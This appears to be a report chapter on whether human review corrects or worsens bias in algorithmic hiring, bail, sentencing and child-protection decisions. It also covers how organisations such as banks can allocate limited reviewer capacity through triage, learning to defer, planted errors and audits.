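*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the University of Washington, tested whether people pass on a machine's racial bias. Its 528 participants, all in the United States, chose candidates to interview for jobs ranging from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. Each had four minutes to pick three of five men. Two were white, two were Black, Hispanic or Asian, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unqualified, which let the researchers discard the answers of people who weren't paying attention.

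Some of the simulated AI recommendations were neutral, some had a moderate bias based on tests of real language models, and some were severely biased, recommending every candidate of one race and none of the other. Anyone who avoided the unqualified man had to choose three of the remaining four, so one race always got two of the three places.

For well-paid jobs, participants gave white men two places about 49 per cent of the time without advice, 90 per cent of the time when the AI recommended only white men, and 9 per cent of the time when it recommended only the other candidates. When the AI was moderately biased, participants' choices were statistically indistinguishable from the AI's.

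The design guaranteed each race at least one interview place, so the figure of 90 per cent does not mean that hardly anybody else got an interview. A white candidate had about a 95 per cent chance of selection and a non-white candidate about 55 per cent, which is still a very large gap between equally qualified people. Following the AI completely would have produced chances of 100 and 50 per cent, so the participants reduced its severe bias a little. But they treated candidates far less equally than they did without the AI.

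The participants' own prejudices don't seem to explain this. Neither their stated beliefs about race and status nor their scores on a test of unconscious associations helped predict their choices. Some people were swayed by the AI's advice even though they called it poor or unimportant. Taking the association test before choosing candidates seemed to make people about 13 per cent more likely to pick those who didn't fit the stereotype for the job, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

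Two features of the experiment probably made participants more likely to follow the AI than recruiters would be. The candidates were equally good, so participants lost nothing by accepting its recommendations. Each participant also saw only one moderately biased and one severely biased set of recommendations, which is too few to reveal a pattern. A recruiter who saw 200 sets might notice that the software never recommended a Black candidate, but would be much less likely to notice a moderate bias unless somebody counted the recommendations by race.

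### The European Commission's experiment

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,411 hiring and banking professionals, recruited in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023.

The "applicants" were 528 members of the public who had already done two tasks. In one, a stand-in for job performance, they added up numbers for five minutes. In the other, a stand-in for loan repayment, they decided how much of the money they received to pay back. The researchers trained AI models on the results. Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs and earned money according to how well one of the chosen applicants had done.

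The researchers divided the professionals into three groups of similar size. One group had no AI. Another had a "fair" AI that used applicants' age, education, income and interview score but not gender or nationality. The third had a "generic" AI that also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and somewhat favoured Germans. The professionals knew which kind they had, and the researchers warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

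Gaudeul and colleagues report that the professionals followed the AI's advice in 55 per cent of cases, whether or not the AI was fair. The warning evidently didn't make people more sceptical of the discriminatory version. But a coin toss between two applicants would match the AI's advice half the time, so 55 per cent is far from rubber-stamping. Even when the AI graded one applicant far above the other, the professionals chose the better-graded one only about 55 per cent of the time. Most of them would have earned more by always following either AI.

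Even this weak influence changed whom they chose. Without AI, the professionals favoured women, although 51 per cent of them had said they preferred men. The preference for women disappeared when they used the fair AI, and they favoured men when they used the generic AI.

The results for nationality were different. Without AI, the professionals favoured German applicants, and the fair AI did not reduce this bias. When stating their preferences beforehand, both the German and the Italian professionals had tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality.

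Compared with the fair AI, which gave nationality no weight, reviewers added discrimination by nationality. Professionals who used the fair AI discriminated less by gender than those who had no AI, and about as much by nationality. The AI was "fair" only in a narrow sense, because it still used income and so could have put women at a disadvantage if they earned less than the men.

Gaudeul and colleagues had worried that prejudiced reviewers might start from even a fair AI's recommendations and adjust them to suit their own preferences. They found no sign of this, as personal preferences affected choices about equally in all three groups. They do conclude that people followed the generic AI more often when its recommendations reflected preferences like their own. But that would happen even if people ignored the AI, because their own choices would often match its recommendations.

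The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. Its gender result supports this well, since professionals who favoured women when working alone favoured men when a biased AI advised them.

The Commission's professionals resisted advice much more than the participants in the American experiment. This may be because they were professionals, but the tasks also differed. The professionals' applicants varied in education, income and interview score, so a professional who disagreed with the AI usually had some reason to prefer the other applicant.

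### Judges in Kentucky and Virginia

Kentucky's bail reform is the clearest case outside the laboratory of judges overriding recommendations unequally. The state's risk score adds up points for factors such as a pending case or an earlier failure to appear in court (McKay 2025, *Who decides?*). Judges learned whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011 a new law recommended that they not require money bail from defendants at low or moderate risk, a group that covered about 90 per cent of cases.

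In a March 2024 version of the study of bail recommendations, Albright found that Black defendants were 9.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail. Black defendants had somewhat higher scores on average, so they would still have been 3.3 points less likely to avoid it if the recommendation alone had decided every case.

Before the law, judges treated Black and white defendants at low or moderate risk similarly. The recommendation raised the share who avoided money bail by 17.5 percentage points among white defendants and 9.4 points among Black defendants.

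Albright's evidence suggests that the racial difference came mainly from differences between judges, rather than from individual judges being more lenient to white defendants than to Black defendants with the same score. Judges who saw many Black defendants responded less to the recommendation in all their cases. After Albright allowed for differences between judges, the racial difference shrank by 75 per cent and was no longer statistically significant.

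For example, suppose two judges each decide 1,000 cases and at first require no money bail in 30 per cent of them. One sees 50 Black defendants and 950 white ones, follows the new recommendation, and raises her rate to 50 per cent for both groups. The other sees 300 Black defendants and 700 white ones, and stays at 30 per cent. Neither judge treats anyone differently because of race, but across both courts about 42 per cent of white defendants now avoid money bail, compared with 33 per cent of Black defendants.

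Albright suggests that judges in more racially mixed places may feel that a recommendation gives them less protection from blame. Other explanations are possible, since the link between a judge's response and the racial mix of her defendants was no longer statistically significant once Albright controlled for whether the county was rural. The April 2025 version of the paper has no section on race, so these findings come from the earlier draft.

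In Virginia, judges see a risk score when sentencing people for some felonies. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentences in response to the score but systematically departed from the associated recommendations. Introducing the score did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment.

Stevenson reported racial disparities both in the score and in how judges applied it, according to a talk summary in the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote* (2021). Albright says the two researchers found that judges in Virginia, like those in Kentucky, could be more lenient towards white defendants than towards Black defendants with the same score. The comparison covers only people whose judges had the score, so it doesn't establish whether sentencing was more or less equal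 before Virginia introduced it.

In Virginia, judges' overrides also protected young defendants from a score that counted against them. Stevenson and Doleac simulated sentencing as if judges had strictly followed the recommendations, and found that fewer people would have gone to prison but young people would have received longer sentences. Abolishing overrides to prevent racial bias would have removed that protection, unless the state also changed how the recommendations treated age.

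Laboratory evidence on criminal risk scores is consistent with the Kentucky draft. Green reports that in two sets of experiments he published with Chen in 2019, people showed racial bias in how they combined an algorithm's advice with their own predictions. A later experiment by Green and Chen and work by other researchers also suggest that people who see a risk score give risk more weight, relative to other considerations, in simulated bail and sentencing decisions.

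When judges give the score more weight, a racial gap can widen even if they use the score identically for everyone and override nothing. In Kentucky, the average score was 6.4 for Black defendants and 5.3 for white defendants. If a judge begins to care more about the score and less about other factors, such as whether a defendant would lose a job while in jail, the group with higher scores will do worse on average.

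### Child protection staff

Research on child protection is more favourable to human review. Cheng and colleagues concluded that staff at the Allegheny County hotline reduced a racial disparity in the recommendations of their risk-scoring tool. After the county supplied better data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues repeated the work and got the same main result (*Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, 2022).

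If the tool alone had decided, 67.9 per cent of Black children and 50.0 per cent of white children would have been investigated, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Staff using the tool investigated 50.2 per cent of Black children and 43.1 per cent of white children, a gap of 7.1 points. These figures exclude reports on which staff had no choice.

The size of the improvement depends on which children would be investigated if the tool decided alone. Stapleton and colleagues assumed that this would be every child the tool labelled high-risk, or 58 per cent of all the children. Staff investigated about 47 per cent of the Black and white children. Under a stricter rule, only children with the tool's highest warning would have been investigated, which would have meant 32.5 per cent of Black children and 20.8 per cent of white children. That gap of 11.7 points is still larger than the gap left by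 staff, but much closer to it.

It is also unclear whether staff set out to correct a racial bias. Their figures are consistent with investigating about 63 per cent of the children labelled high-risk and 23 per cent of the others, regardless of race. Other combinations fit equally well, so this doesn't prove that staff ignored race, but ordinary disagreement with the tool could have produced the whole improvement. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that Allegheny staff's willingness to follow the tool did not differ by race in a way that would have compounded earlier injustices.

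In Allegheny County, the racial disparity in staff decisions was about the same with the tool as without it. Before the county introduced the tool, staff investigated 50.5 per cent of Black children and 42.7 per cent of white children, a gap of 7.8 points. The abstract of a related study, listed by The Talking Machines, also reports that disparities were no different from those before the tool, and much smaller than the algorithm alone would have produced. Human review seems to have prevented the algorithm from increasing the disparity without doing much to reduce it.

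Some of that old disparity may reflect real differences in children's need for protection. Stapleton and colleagues also found a Black–white accuracy gap of 13.6 points for the tool alone and 5.8 points for staff using it. They advise caution, partly because an investigation can affect the outcome the tool predicts. When they corrected the data, the comparison of overall accuracy reversed, and they no longer think it shows whether staff or the tool were more accurate.

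*Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomised trial comparing staff decisions made with and without access to an algorithm's score. The trial covered 4,681 children in an American county where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. For randomly selected families, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether a child would enter foster care, but was free to ignore it.

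Without the score, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average risk than other children with similar risk. With it, they investigated the two groups at similar rates. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score helped social workers compare a low-risk Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype.

The trial included only 170 Black children, however, and some of the groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23. In a group of that size, one decision changes the investigation rate by more than four percentage points, so the direction of the result is more credible than its size. Grimon and Mills didn't detect more harm to the low-risk Black children whom teams did not select for investigation, but the trial was too small to rule it out.

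The trial also used hospital records to measure harm to children. Admissions for injuries fell by 21 per cent among all children whose teams had the score. The gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income seemed to fall by half or more, but these reductions were not statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result for them because of an error in how a statistical program combined the estimates.

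Nobody in the trial let the algorithm decide alone, so Grimon and Mills had to estimate how it would have performed. They concluded that teams with the score would probably have done better than the algorithm and investigated Hispanic and low-income children less disproportionately. If so, the score reduced one bias in human decisions, and human review guarded against others that the algorithm would have introduced. This is the most hopeful result for human review, but the comparison with the algorithm alone depends on a simulation.

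A second randomised trial had a less striking but also reassuring result. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo studied 4,752 referrals in Northampton County and found no evidence that giving supervisors a risk score widened racial disparities in decisions or outcomes. Like the trial by Grimon and Mills, this one compared people who had the score with people who didn't, so it provides little evidence about whether supervisors were fairer than the score would have been by itself.

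### Why the comparison matters

The table gives the racial gap, in percentage points, for the three settings where researchers have figures for both comparisons. For hiring, this is the difference between white and non-white candidates' chances of an interview for a well-paid job when the AI recommends only white men. For Kentucky and Allegheny, it is the gap between white and Black people.

| Decision | Software alone | People using the software | People without it |
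|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing men to interview (Wilson and colleagues) | 50 | 40 | under 1 |
| Avoiding money bail in Kentucky (Albright) | 3.3 | 9.3 | 1.4 |
| Investigating a child's family in Allegheny County (Stapleton and colleagues) | 17.9 | 7.1 | 7.8 |

The last figure for Kentucky describes judges before the recommendation, and most of them probably already knew the defendant's risk level. The figures also measure different decisions, so a nine-point gap in bail isn't necessarily worse than a seven-point gap in investigations.

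Removing human discretion would have narrowed the racial gap in Kentucky and widened it in Allegheny. This may be partly because Allegheny's staff decided cases for a single county, while Kentucky's judges worked in counties with very different populations and could each respond to the recommendation in their own way. A bank could avoid this problem with one central review team. If it left reviews to its branches, it could treat customers unequally even if every branch treated its own customers alike.

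Reviewers can also counter some biases more easily than others. Allegheny staff could consult information that the tool lacked, but participants in the hiring experiment had four similar CVs and no way of telling that the AI had chosen by race. A loan officer who sees only a score and the data behind it will have much the same difficulty detecting bias in the bank's software.

### Who asks for review and who wins

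All of these studies concern human involvement, and there is much less evidence on who asks for human intervention. Green and Huq expect poorer and less informed people to ask less often, but neither has data on this. The Medicare Advantage and Facebook figures divide appeals by insurer, type of care or type of content, not by the race or income of the person appealing.

Suppose software wrongly refuses 1,000 people in each of two groups. In the first group 400 of them ask for a review, and in the second 200 do. If the reviewer corrects half of the mistakes she sees, she helps 200 people in the first group and 100 in the second. That leaves 800 people wrongly refused in the first group and 900 in the second, although both the software and the reviewer treated the groups identically.

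Review creates a disparity in this example, but it leaves both groups better off. Abolishing review would restore equality only by taking away 300 corrections, including 100 from the group that requests review less often.

When a benefit is in limited supply, appeals that help one group can harm another. If a council with 100 flats reverses a refusal, the family that appealed may take a flat that would have gone to someone else. If well-informed families appeal more often, families who didn't know they could appeal may be less likely to get a flat. This is less of a problem for a lender that can make an extra loan.

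Success rates are a poor way to detect unequal treatment by reviewers, because they also depend on who appeals. Suppose the software refuses 1,000 people in each of two groups. In the first group, 100 people appeal and 40 win. In the second, only the 40 people with the clearest cases appeal, and 24 win. The reviewer may have judged every appeal by the same standard. But the second group wins 60 per cent of its appeals and the first wins 40 per cent, so the reviewer appears to favour the second group, even though it gets fewer refusals reversed.

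Groups that request review equally often can still receive unequal service. Meta has only one Maltese-speaking reviewer, for example, so Maltese users may wait longer than German ones. Written appeals may also favour people who write well in the reviewer's language, even if the reviewer tries to judge only the facts.

To tell these problems apart, a bank would need to know how many people it refused in each group, how many of them asked for review, and how many of those succeeded. It would also have to re-examine a sample of uncontested refusals, since members of a group that rarely asks for review may have few grounds for complaint or may not know they can complain. A bank that doesn't record its applicants' ethnicity can't make these comparisons by ethnicity.

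## Whether better procedures can fit review to limited capacity

A controller with too few reviewers can try to prevent some requests or to get better results from the reviews it can carry out. Researchers have tested some procedures for doing this in simulations or in related kinds of work. Regulators recommend others without giving figures for how well they work.

### Preventing unnecessary requests

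The ICO argues that clear explanations spare organisations unnecessary requests. It wants the bank to say, for example, whether it used profiling and whether another organisation's data influenced the decision. Someone who learns that her debts take up most of her income may accept the refusal. The ICO also expects clear information to make people's challenges more relevant, which would save the reviewer time. It gives no figures for either effect.

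A clear explanation can also prompt requests, for example by showing an applicant that the software counted a debt she has repaid. Suppose 100 of 1,000 refusals are wrong. After a vague letter, 20 of the wrongly refused and 60 of the others request review. After a clear letter, 50 of the wrongly refused and 20 of the others do. The number of requests falls only from 80 to 70, but the share from people wrongly refused rises from 25 to 71 per cent. A bank that judged its letters only by the number of requests would miss most of this improvement, and might prefer a letter that discouraged people from asking.

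Correcting a fault for everyone affected can save far more work. In the earlier staffing example, a software fault produced 10,000 requests in a month, enough to occupy about 63 reviewers at 45 minutes per request. If nearly all the requests concern the same fault, the bank can repair the software and reassess everyone. A reviewer might then need only five minutes to confirm each result, which would occupy about seven reviewers for the month.

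This also helps people who never request review. If a fault wrongly refuses 400 people and 2 per cent of them request review, answering those requests corrects at most eight refusals. The bank can find the other 392 only if its reviewers record why they reversed a decision and somebody looks for repeated causes. Michigan's unemployment agency showed that large-scale correction is possible by re-examining fraud findings that nobody had appealed, though this took two years. Mass correction does little for someone whose file contains a unique mistake.

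### Limiting automated refusals

Naito proposes capping the work that enters review. A patent office, for example, might limit its examiners to a total of 100 hours of review a week and carry unfinished applications over to the next. It would estimate the burden of each application from countable features such as its length and number of claims. People who submitted unusually many or complex applications would have to wait before theirs joined the queue.

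The cap keeps examiners from rushing, but a backlog still builds up if work arrives faster than they can finish it. In Naito's simulation, the scheme postponed overload by a median of three years compared with expanding capacity alone. The simulation used assumed values, and in most runs the advantage disappeared if the scheme's effect faded within about six years.

A bank can't simply apply such a cap to requests for review. A refused borrower in the UK is entitled to an answer within a month, or three months in some cases, whereas a patent applicant can wait and keep the original filing date. But the bank can limit the refusals that lead to requests. Naito excludes medical diagnosis by a fixed staff from the argument because the institution controls its own caseload. A bank that chooses how many refusals to automate is in a similar position.

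If a bank's reviewers can complete *K* reviews a month and the request rate is *q*, the bank can issue *K*/*q* automated refusals a month without falling behind. Eight reviewers who together complete 1,280 reviews a month could support 64,000 refusals at a request rate of 2 per cent, but only 6,400 at 20 per cent. A cautious bank would set its limit by assuming a high rate and have people decide the cases beyond that limit.

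Pausing the software when requests or reversals suddenly rise would cost less. Suppose a company issues 50,000 automated refusals a month, and a fault raises the request rate to 20 per cent. If the company pauses the software after a week, it will have issued about 11,700 refusals and can expect 2,300 requests, instead of 10,000 from a full month. Staff would have to decide new applications until the software was repaired, so a benefits agency with a backlog would still keep people waiting.

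### Choosing cases through learning to defer

A triage rule chooses which cases a limited number of reviewers will examine. The simplest rule sends them the cases in which the software is least confident, but a person may be no better than the software at those cases. A method called learning to defer also estimates how likely each reviewer is to be right, and sends people the cases where they are expected to do better than the software.

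Suppose a bank has two files and estimates the chance that each possible decision-maker would get them right.

| | Software | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| File 1 | 60% | 90% | 80% |
| File 2 | 55% | 85% | 60% |

If only reviewer B is available and has time for one file, a rule based on the software's confidence sends her file 2. The expected number of correct decisions is then 1.2. Sending her file 1 instead raises it to 1.35, because she improves on the software much more on that file.

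With no limit on workload, reviewer A would take both files. If each reviewer has time for only one, giving file 1 to reviewer A, who is best at it, leaves file 2 with reviewer B, and the expected number of correct decisions is 1.5. Swapping the files raises it to 1.65. A bank therefore has to allocate a whole batch of files together. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) tries to solve this problem.

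Their method trains one model to estimate whether the software will be right and another to estimate whether each reviewer will be. A program then searches for the allocation of cases with the highest expected number of correct decisions, within each reviewer's limit for the day or other period. The method can also give more weight to the more serious kind of mistake. It needs only one reviewer's decision on each past case, whereas earlier methods generally needed every reviewer's.

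Alves and colleagues, most of whom worked at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, tested it on artificial applications to open bank accounts, modelled on real ones. One program flagged suspicious applications, which nine simulated analysts and a second program shared roughly equally. In the main version of the test, accepting a fraudulent application counted about 17.5 times as much as rejecting an honest one. The table gives the average weighted total of errors per 100 flagged applications, with each accepted fraud counting as 1.

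| How the flagged applications were decided | Fewer applications flagged | More applications flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Reject them all | 4.79 | 5.27 |
| Software alone | 4.58 | 4.01 |
| Analysts and software, random allocation | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Analysts and software, earlier learning-to-defer method | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| Analysts and software, new method with workload limits | 3.4 | 3.19 |

Across six scenarios with different costs and numbers of flagged applications, the new method reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4 per cent. It clearly beat the earlier method in five scenarios but did no better than random allocation in the sixth. Much of the improvement over software alone came from involving the analysts at all, since even random allocation reduced the cost by about an eighth in both columns of the table.

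However, the analysts' errors followed formulas, and the researchers designed the analysts to do better on average than rejecting every flagged application. The test is good evidence that the allocation method works if a bank can predict its reviewers' mistakes, but it doesn't show that a bank can predict them. *FiFAR* (2023), which offers a similar dataset with 50 simulated analysts, explains that large collections of human decisions are scarce and expensive to produce. Alves and colleagues gave their models about 2,900 past decisions per analyst. A reviewer who completes 160 cases a month would need about 18 months to make that many decisions, and the bank would also have to know which ones were right.

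Real reviewers' accuracy and availability also vary with workload and fatigue, as *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) notes. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) acknowledges that its theory leaves out such changes. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) treats the burden of sending a case to a person as dependent on how busy the reviewers are, so a case worth sending to an idle reviewer may not be worth adding to a long queue. Its system learns during use, but it receives human feedback late and only on the cases it sends to reviewers.

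Triage can make reviewers less accurate. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, asked 226 people to each classify 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. Participants correctly identified 72 per cent of the smooth galaxies when half the images were smooth, but 62 per cent when 90 per cent were. They did worse on whichever kind was more common. After a long run of identical answers, they seemed to doubt themselves and give the wrong answer, although this explanation comes from an exploratory analysis. A reviewer whose files are nearly all correct refusals might similarly reverse one because the run seems too long. Pesenti and colleagues suggest warning people that the mix may be uneven.

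### How triage can widen disparities

Selecting cases by the software's confidence works badly for groups about whom the software is confidently wrong. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), Jones, Sagawa and colleagues tested this on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. They excluded the cases in which each model had the least confidence and measured its accuracy on the rest.

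Average accuracy rose in all five datasets, but the groups with the lowest accuracy improved less than the others or became less accurate. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the model answered only the half of cases with the highest confidence scores. Its accuracy rose from 65 to 75 per cent on the worst group and from 77 to 95 per cent on the next-worst. In a task about hair colour in photographs, accuracy on the worst group fell.

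The models had learned shortcuts. For example, patients with fluid around a lung often have a chest tube, so a model may learn to detect the tube and miss untreated patients. If it classifies such a patient as healthy with high confidence, triage won't send the X-ray to a doctor.

Suppose a bank's software makes 50 mistakes among 1,000 applicants in one group and 100 among 1,000 in another. Triage sends reviewers 40 of the first group's mistakes but only 30 of the second's, because the software more often assigns high confidence to its mistakes about the second group. If reviewers correct half of the mistakes they see and add none, 30 remain in the first group and 85 in the second. Both error rates fall, but the second group's goes from twice the first's to nearly three times the first's.

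Jones and colleagues measured only the cases the model kept, so they didn't test whether human reviewers would narrow the gap on the others. Most of the groups they compared were not social groups such as men and women. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) addresses discrimination more directly. It points out that software is often most uncertain about under-represented groups, so a person may decide their cases more often. This helps them only if the reviewers are fairer or more accurate than the software.

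Referral rates don't always differ much between groups. In *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), models that predicted how pupils would answer mathematics questions withheld a fifth of their predictions overall, and between 19 and 22 per cent for each gender category. The rate was higher for older pupils, probably because their questions were harder. But equal referral rates don't guarantee equal accuracy, since a model can refer the same share of two groups and still make more high-confidence errors about one.

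Jones and colleagues reduced the disparity by training models to be about equally accurate for every group before selecting cases. This requires knowing each person's group in the training data, which a bank may not record. Review on request also protects applicants, because someone who knows the software has made a mistake can ask for a human reviewer even when the software's confidence score is high.

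### Why spot checks can't replace a request

Under the ICO's draft guidance, a bank can't save time by checking a sample of its automated refusals and declining individual requests for review, because the person affected has to be able to start a review and a spot check is started by the organisation. The guidance also tells organisations to apply the safeguards consistently, not at their discretion case by case. The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September 2026 (DCMS, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026).

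Random checks can't replace review on request, for practical as well as legal reasons. If a bank checks 5 per cent of its refusals at random, a wrongly refused applicant has a one-in-20 chance that anyone will open her file. Even then, the reviewer won't see the payslip she would have sent, because nobody has asked her for it. The same objection applies to triage. A bank may use a model to choose files for additional checks, but it can't turn down an applicant's request because the model predicts that a reviewer would agree with the software.

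Spot checks won't exempt the bank from the rules on automated decisions either because, according to Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM*, they are not enough to count as meaningful human involvement in the original decisions. They are still a good way to find faults that nobody has complained about. The EDPS recommends checking more cases where the risk is high or the software's confidence is low, and using what reviewers find to improve the software.

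### Recording a judgement before seeing the software's

The EDPS suggests that reviewers record their own judgement first when a decision isn't urgent, and says this can reduce automation bias. But the experts in the pathology experiment made their own estimates first and still switched to wrong answers more often than to right ones.

The written record is still useful because it lets the bank count how often a reviewer abandons a correct judgement. It is harder to obtain when an applicant has asked for review, because the reviewer already knows that the software refused the application. The bank can hide only the score and the reasons until the reviewer has read the file.

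*Unequal Uncertainty* describes a narrower arrangement, in which people don't see the software's uncertain predictions. They have to judge those cases themselves, but can still be misled by confident predictions that are wrong.

### Planted errors

The bank can directly measure how many errors a reviewer catches by planting refusals it knows to be wrong. This may also keep her attentive. Pesenti and colleagues cite studies of airport security staff and breast screening in which people more often missed what they were looking for when it was rare. Their own galaxy experiment found the opposite, so reviewers of refusals may not behave like airport screeners. The EDPS cites research in which seeing a system fail during training reduced automation bias.

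A bank needs many planted files to judge one reviewer. If she catches 14 out of 20, her true detection rate could plausibly be from about 48 to 85 per cent. If she catches 70 out of 100, the range narrows to roughly 60 to 78 per cent, but reviewing 100 files would take up more than half of her month. Pooling the results of a whole team is quicker and still shows the bank whether its review works.

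Naito would also use planted errors to set workloads. An institution would compare error rates at different daily caseloads, keep the caseload below the level at which errors begin to rise, and plant errors periodically to check whether performance has slipped. The test cases should also include correct refusals, or a reviewer could get a perfect score by reversing every decision. But an institution can only plant kinds of mistake it already knows about. Reviewers in Michigan who accepted the averaging of wages would have passed any test written by managers who also accepted it.

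### Auditing agreements as well as overrides

Organisations often ask reviewers to justify overrides but not agreements, so they learn little about the errors reviewers miss. According to the EDPS, an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. It is impossible to tell from that figure alone whether the recommendations were good or the officers were inattentive.

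Suppose a bank's reviewers examine 1,000 contested refusals, uphold 700 and reverse 300. An auditor re-examines 100 of each and finds that 10 of the upheld refusals and 20 of the reversals were mistakes. The bank can then estimate that reviewers missed 70 wrong refusals, corrected 240, and reversed 60 correct ones. Review therefore reduced the number of errors from about 310 to about 130. If the auditor had checked only reversals, the bank could have estimated the 60 errors that reviewers added but not the 70 they missed.

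The auditor should not know what the reviewer decided, because that could influence the auditor's own judgement. The auditor often can't know whether a refused applicant would have repaid the loan, so the audit can only measure how often the reviewer agrees with a more careful judgement.

### A second reviewer

The EDPS describes two ways of adding a second reviewer. One reviewer can check the other's decision, or both can judge the file without seeing each other's conclusions. The EDPS expects independent judgements to reduce bias, but gives no figures for how many errors either arrangement catches.

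The rule for settling disagreements between reviewers matters as much as the number of reviewers. The table uses the earlier example of 200 contested refusals, 80 of them wrong. Each reviewer corrects half of the wrong refusals they see and reverses 3 per cent of the right ones. The table assumes that reviewers' mistakes are unrelated and that the second reviewer reads a file only if doing so could change the result.

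| Rule | Files read | Wrong refusals corrected | Right refusals reversed | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 200 | 40 | 4 | 44 |
| Either of two can reverse | 356 | 60 | 7 | 27 |
| Both must agree to reverse | 244 | 20 | 0 | 60 |

Requiring two reviewers to agree before reversing a refusal gives worse results than using one reviewer, though a cautious bank might adopt that rule to avoid bad loans. Letting either reviewer reverse it works much better but takes nearly 80 per cent more reading. The benefit shrinks if both reviewers misunderstand the software in the same way, or if the second usually defers to the first. A bank short of staff might therefore reserve a second reading for refusals that would do the most harm if wrong.

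### Protected time

None of these measures helps much if reviewers have to hurry. The best evidence for protecting their time comes from patent offices. Naito cites research on examiners who had fewer hours for each application after being promoted. They searched less and granted more patents, which were less valid on average. The lost time is a plausible explanation, since promoted examiners presumably have more experience, which should have improved their work.

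Patent examiners do the original assessment themselves, whereas a reviewer of an automated refusal starts with the software's answer and may defer to it even when given more time. A minimum time per case also makes a shortage of reviewers harder to hide. If a bank lengthens each review from 20 minutes to 40, it needs twice as many reviewer hours or half as many requests.

### AI that assists or replaces the reviewer

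Software can take over much of the preparation for a review, such as collecting documents, translating an applicant's letter, and flagging a payslip that contradicts the bank's record. If this reduced a 45-minute review to 25 minutes, a reviewer with 120 hours a month could complete 288 cases instead of 160, enough to handle an 80 per cent increase in requests without hiring.

Naito objects that a program that checks another program can make mistakes too, so the person accountable for the decision still has to check it. The objection is stronger against software that gives a verdict than against software that finds evidence. A reviewer can confirm in seconds that a payslip shows a higher income than the record does, but it takes her longer to check a statement such as "the refusal appears justified", and the experiments on automation bias suggest that reading it would make her more likely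 to agree. A summary can also mislead her if it leaves out the one document that matters and she doesn't look at the original file.

The law limits how much of the review the bank can automate. The ICO's draft says human reviewers should assess any reconsideration before it takes effect, so software may prepare a new decision but shouldn't issue it as human intervention. The Digital Services Act places a similar limit on online platforms, while Brazil's law lets a machine carry out the review.

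A British bank might let software approve the clearest appeals and send only the rest to human reviewers. If the software approved 300 out of 1,000, reviewers would save 225 hours at 45 minutes each. Applicants who got their loan would have little reason to insist on human review, and the others would still receive it. But the software might also approve people who couldn't repay, and applicants could use chatbots to find out which arguments lead to approval.

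If a second program replaces the reviewer entirely, it may make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 contested refusals are wrong, and the second program detects 80 per cent of the errors it doesn't share with the first. It would find 240 if they shared none, but only 80 if 200 came from a false credit record that both programs use. A different model doesn't solve this problem if it relies on the same record.

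Software is easier to test than a human reviewer because the bank can run it on thousands of old files in an afternoon and compare its answers with the known outcomes. But if the bank hasn't discovered that a credit record is false, it will count the software's wrong answer as correct. An applicant with a receipt showing that she repaid the debt can expose the mistake, provided that the human or software reviewing her case is allowed to accept the receipt over the record.
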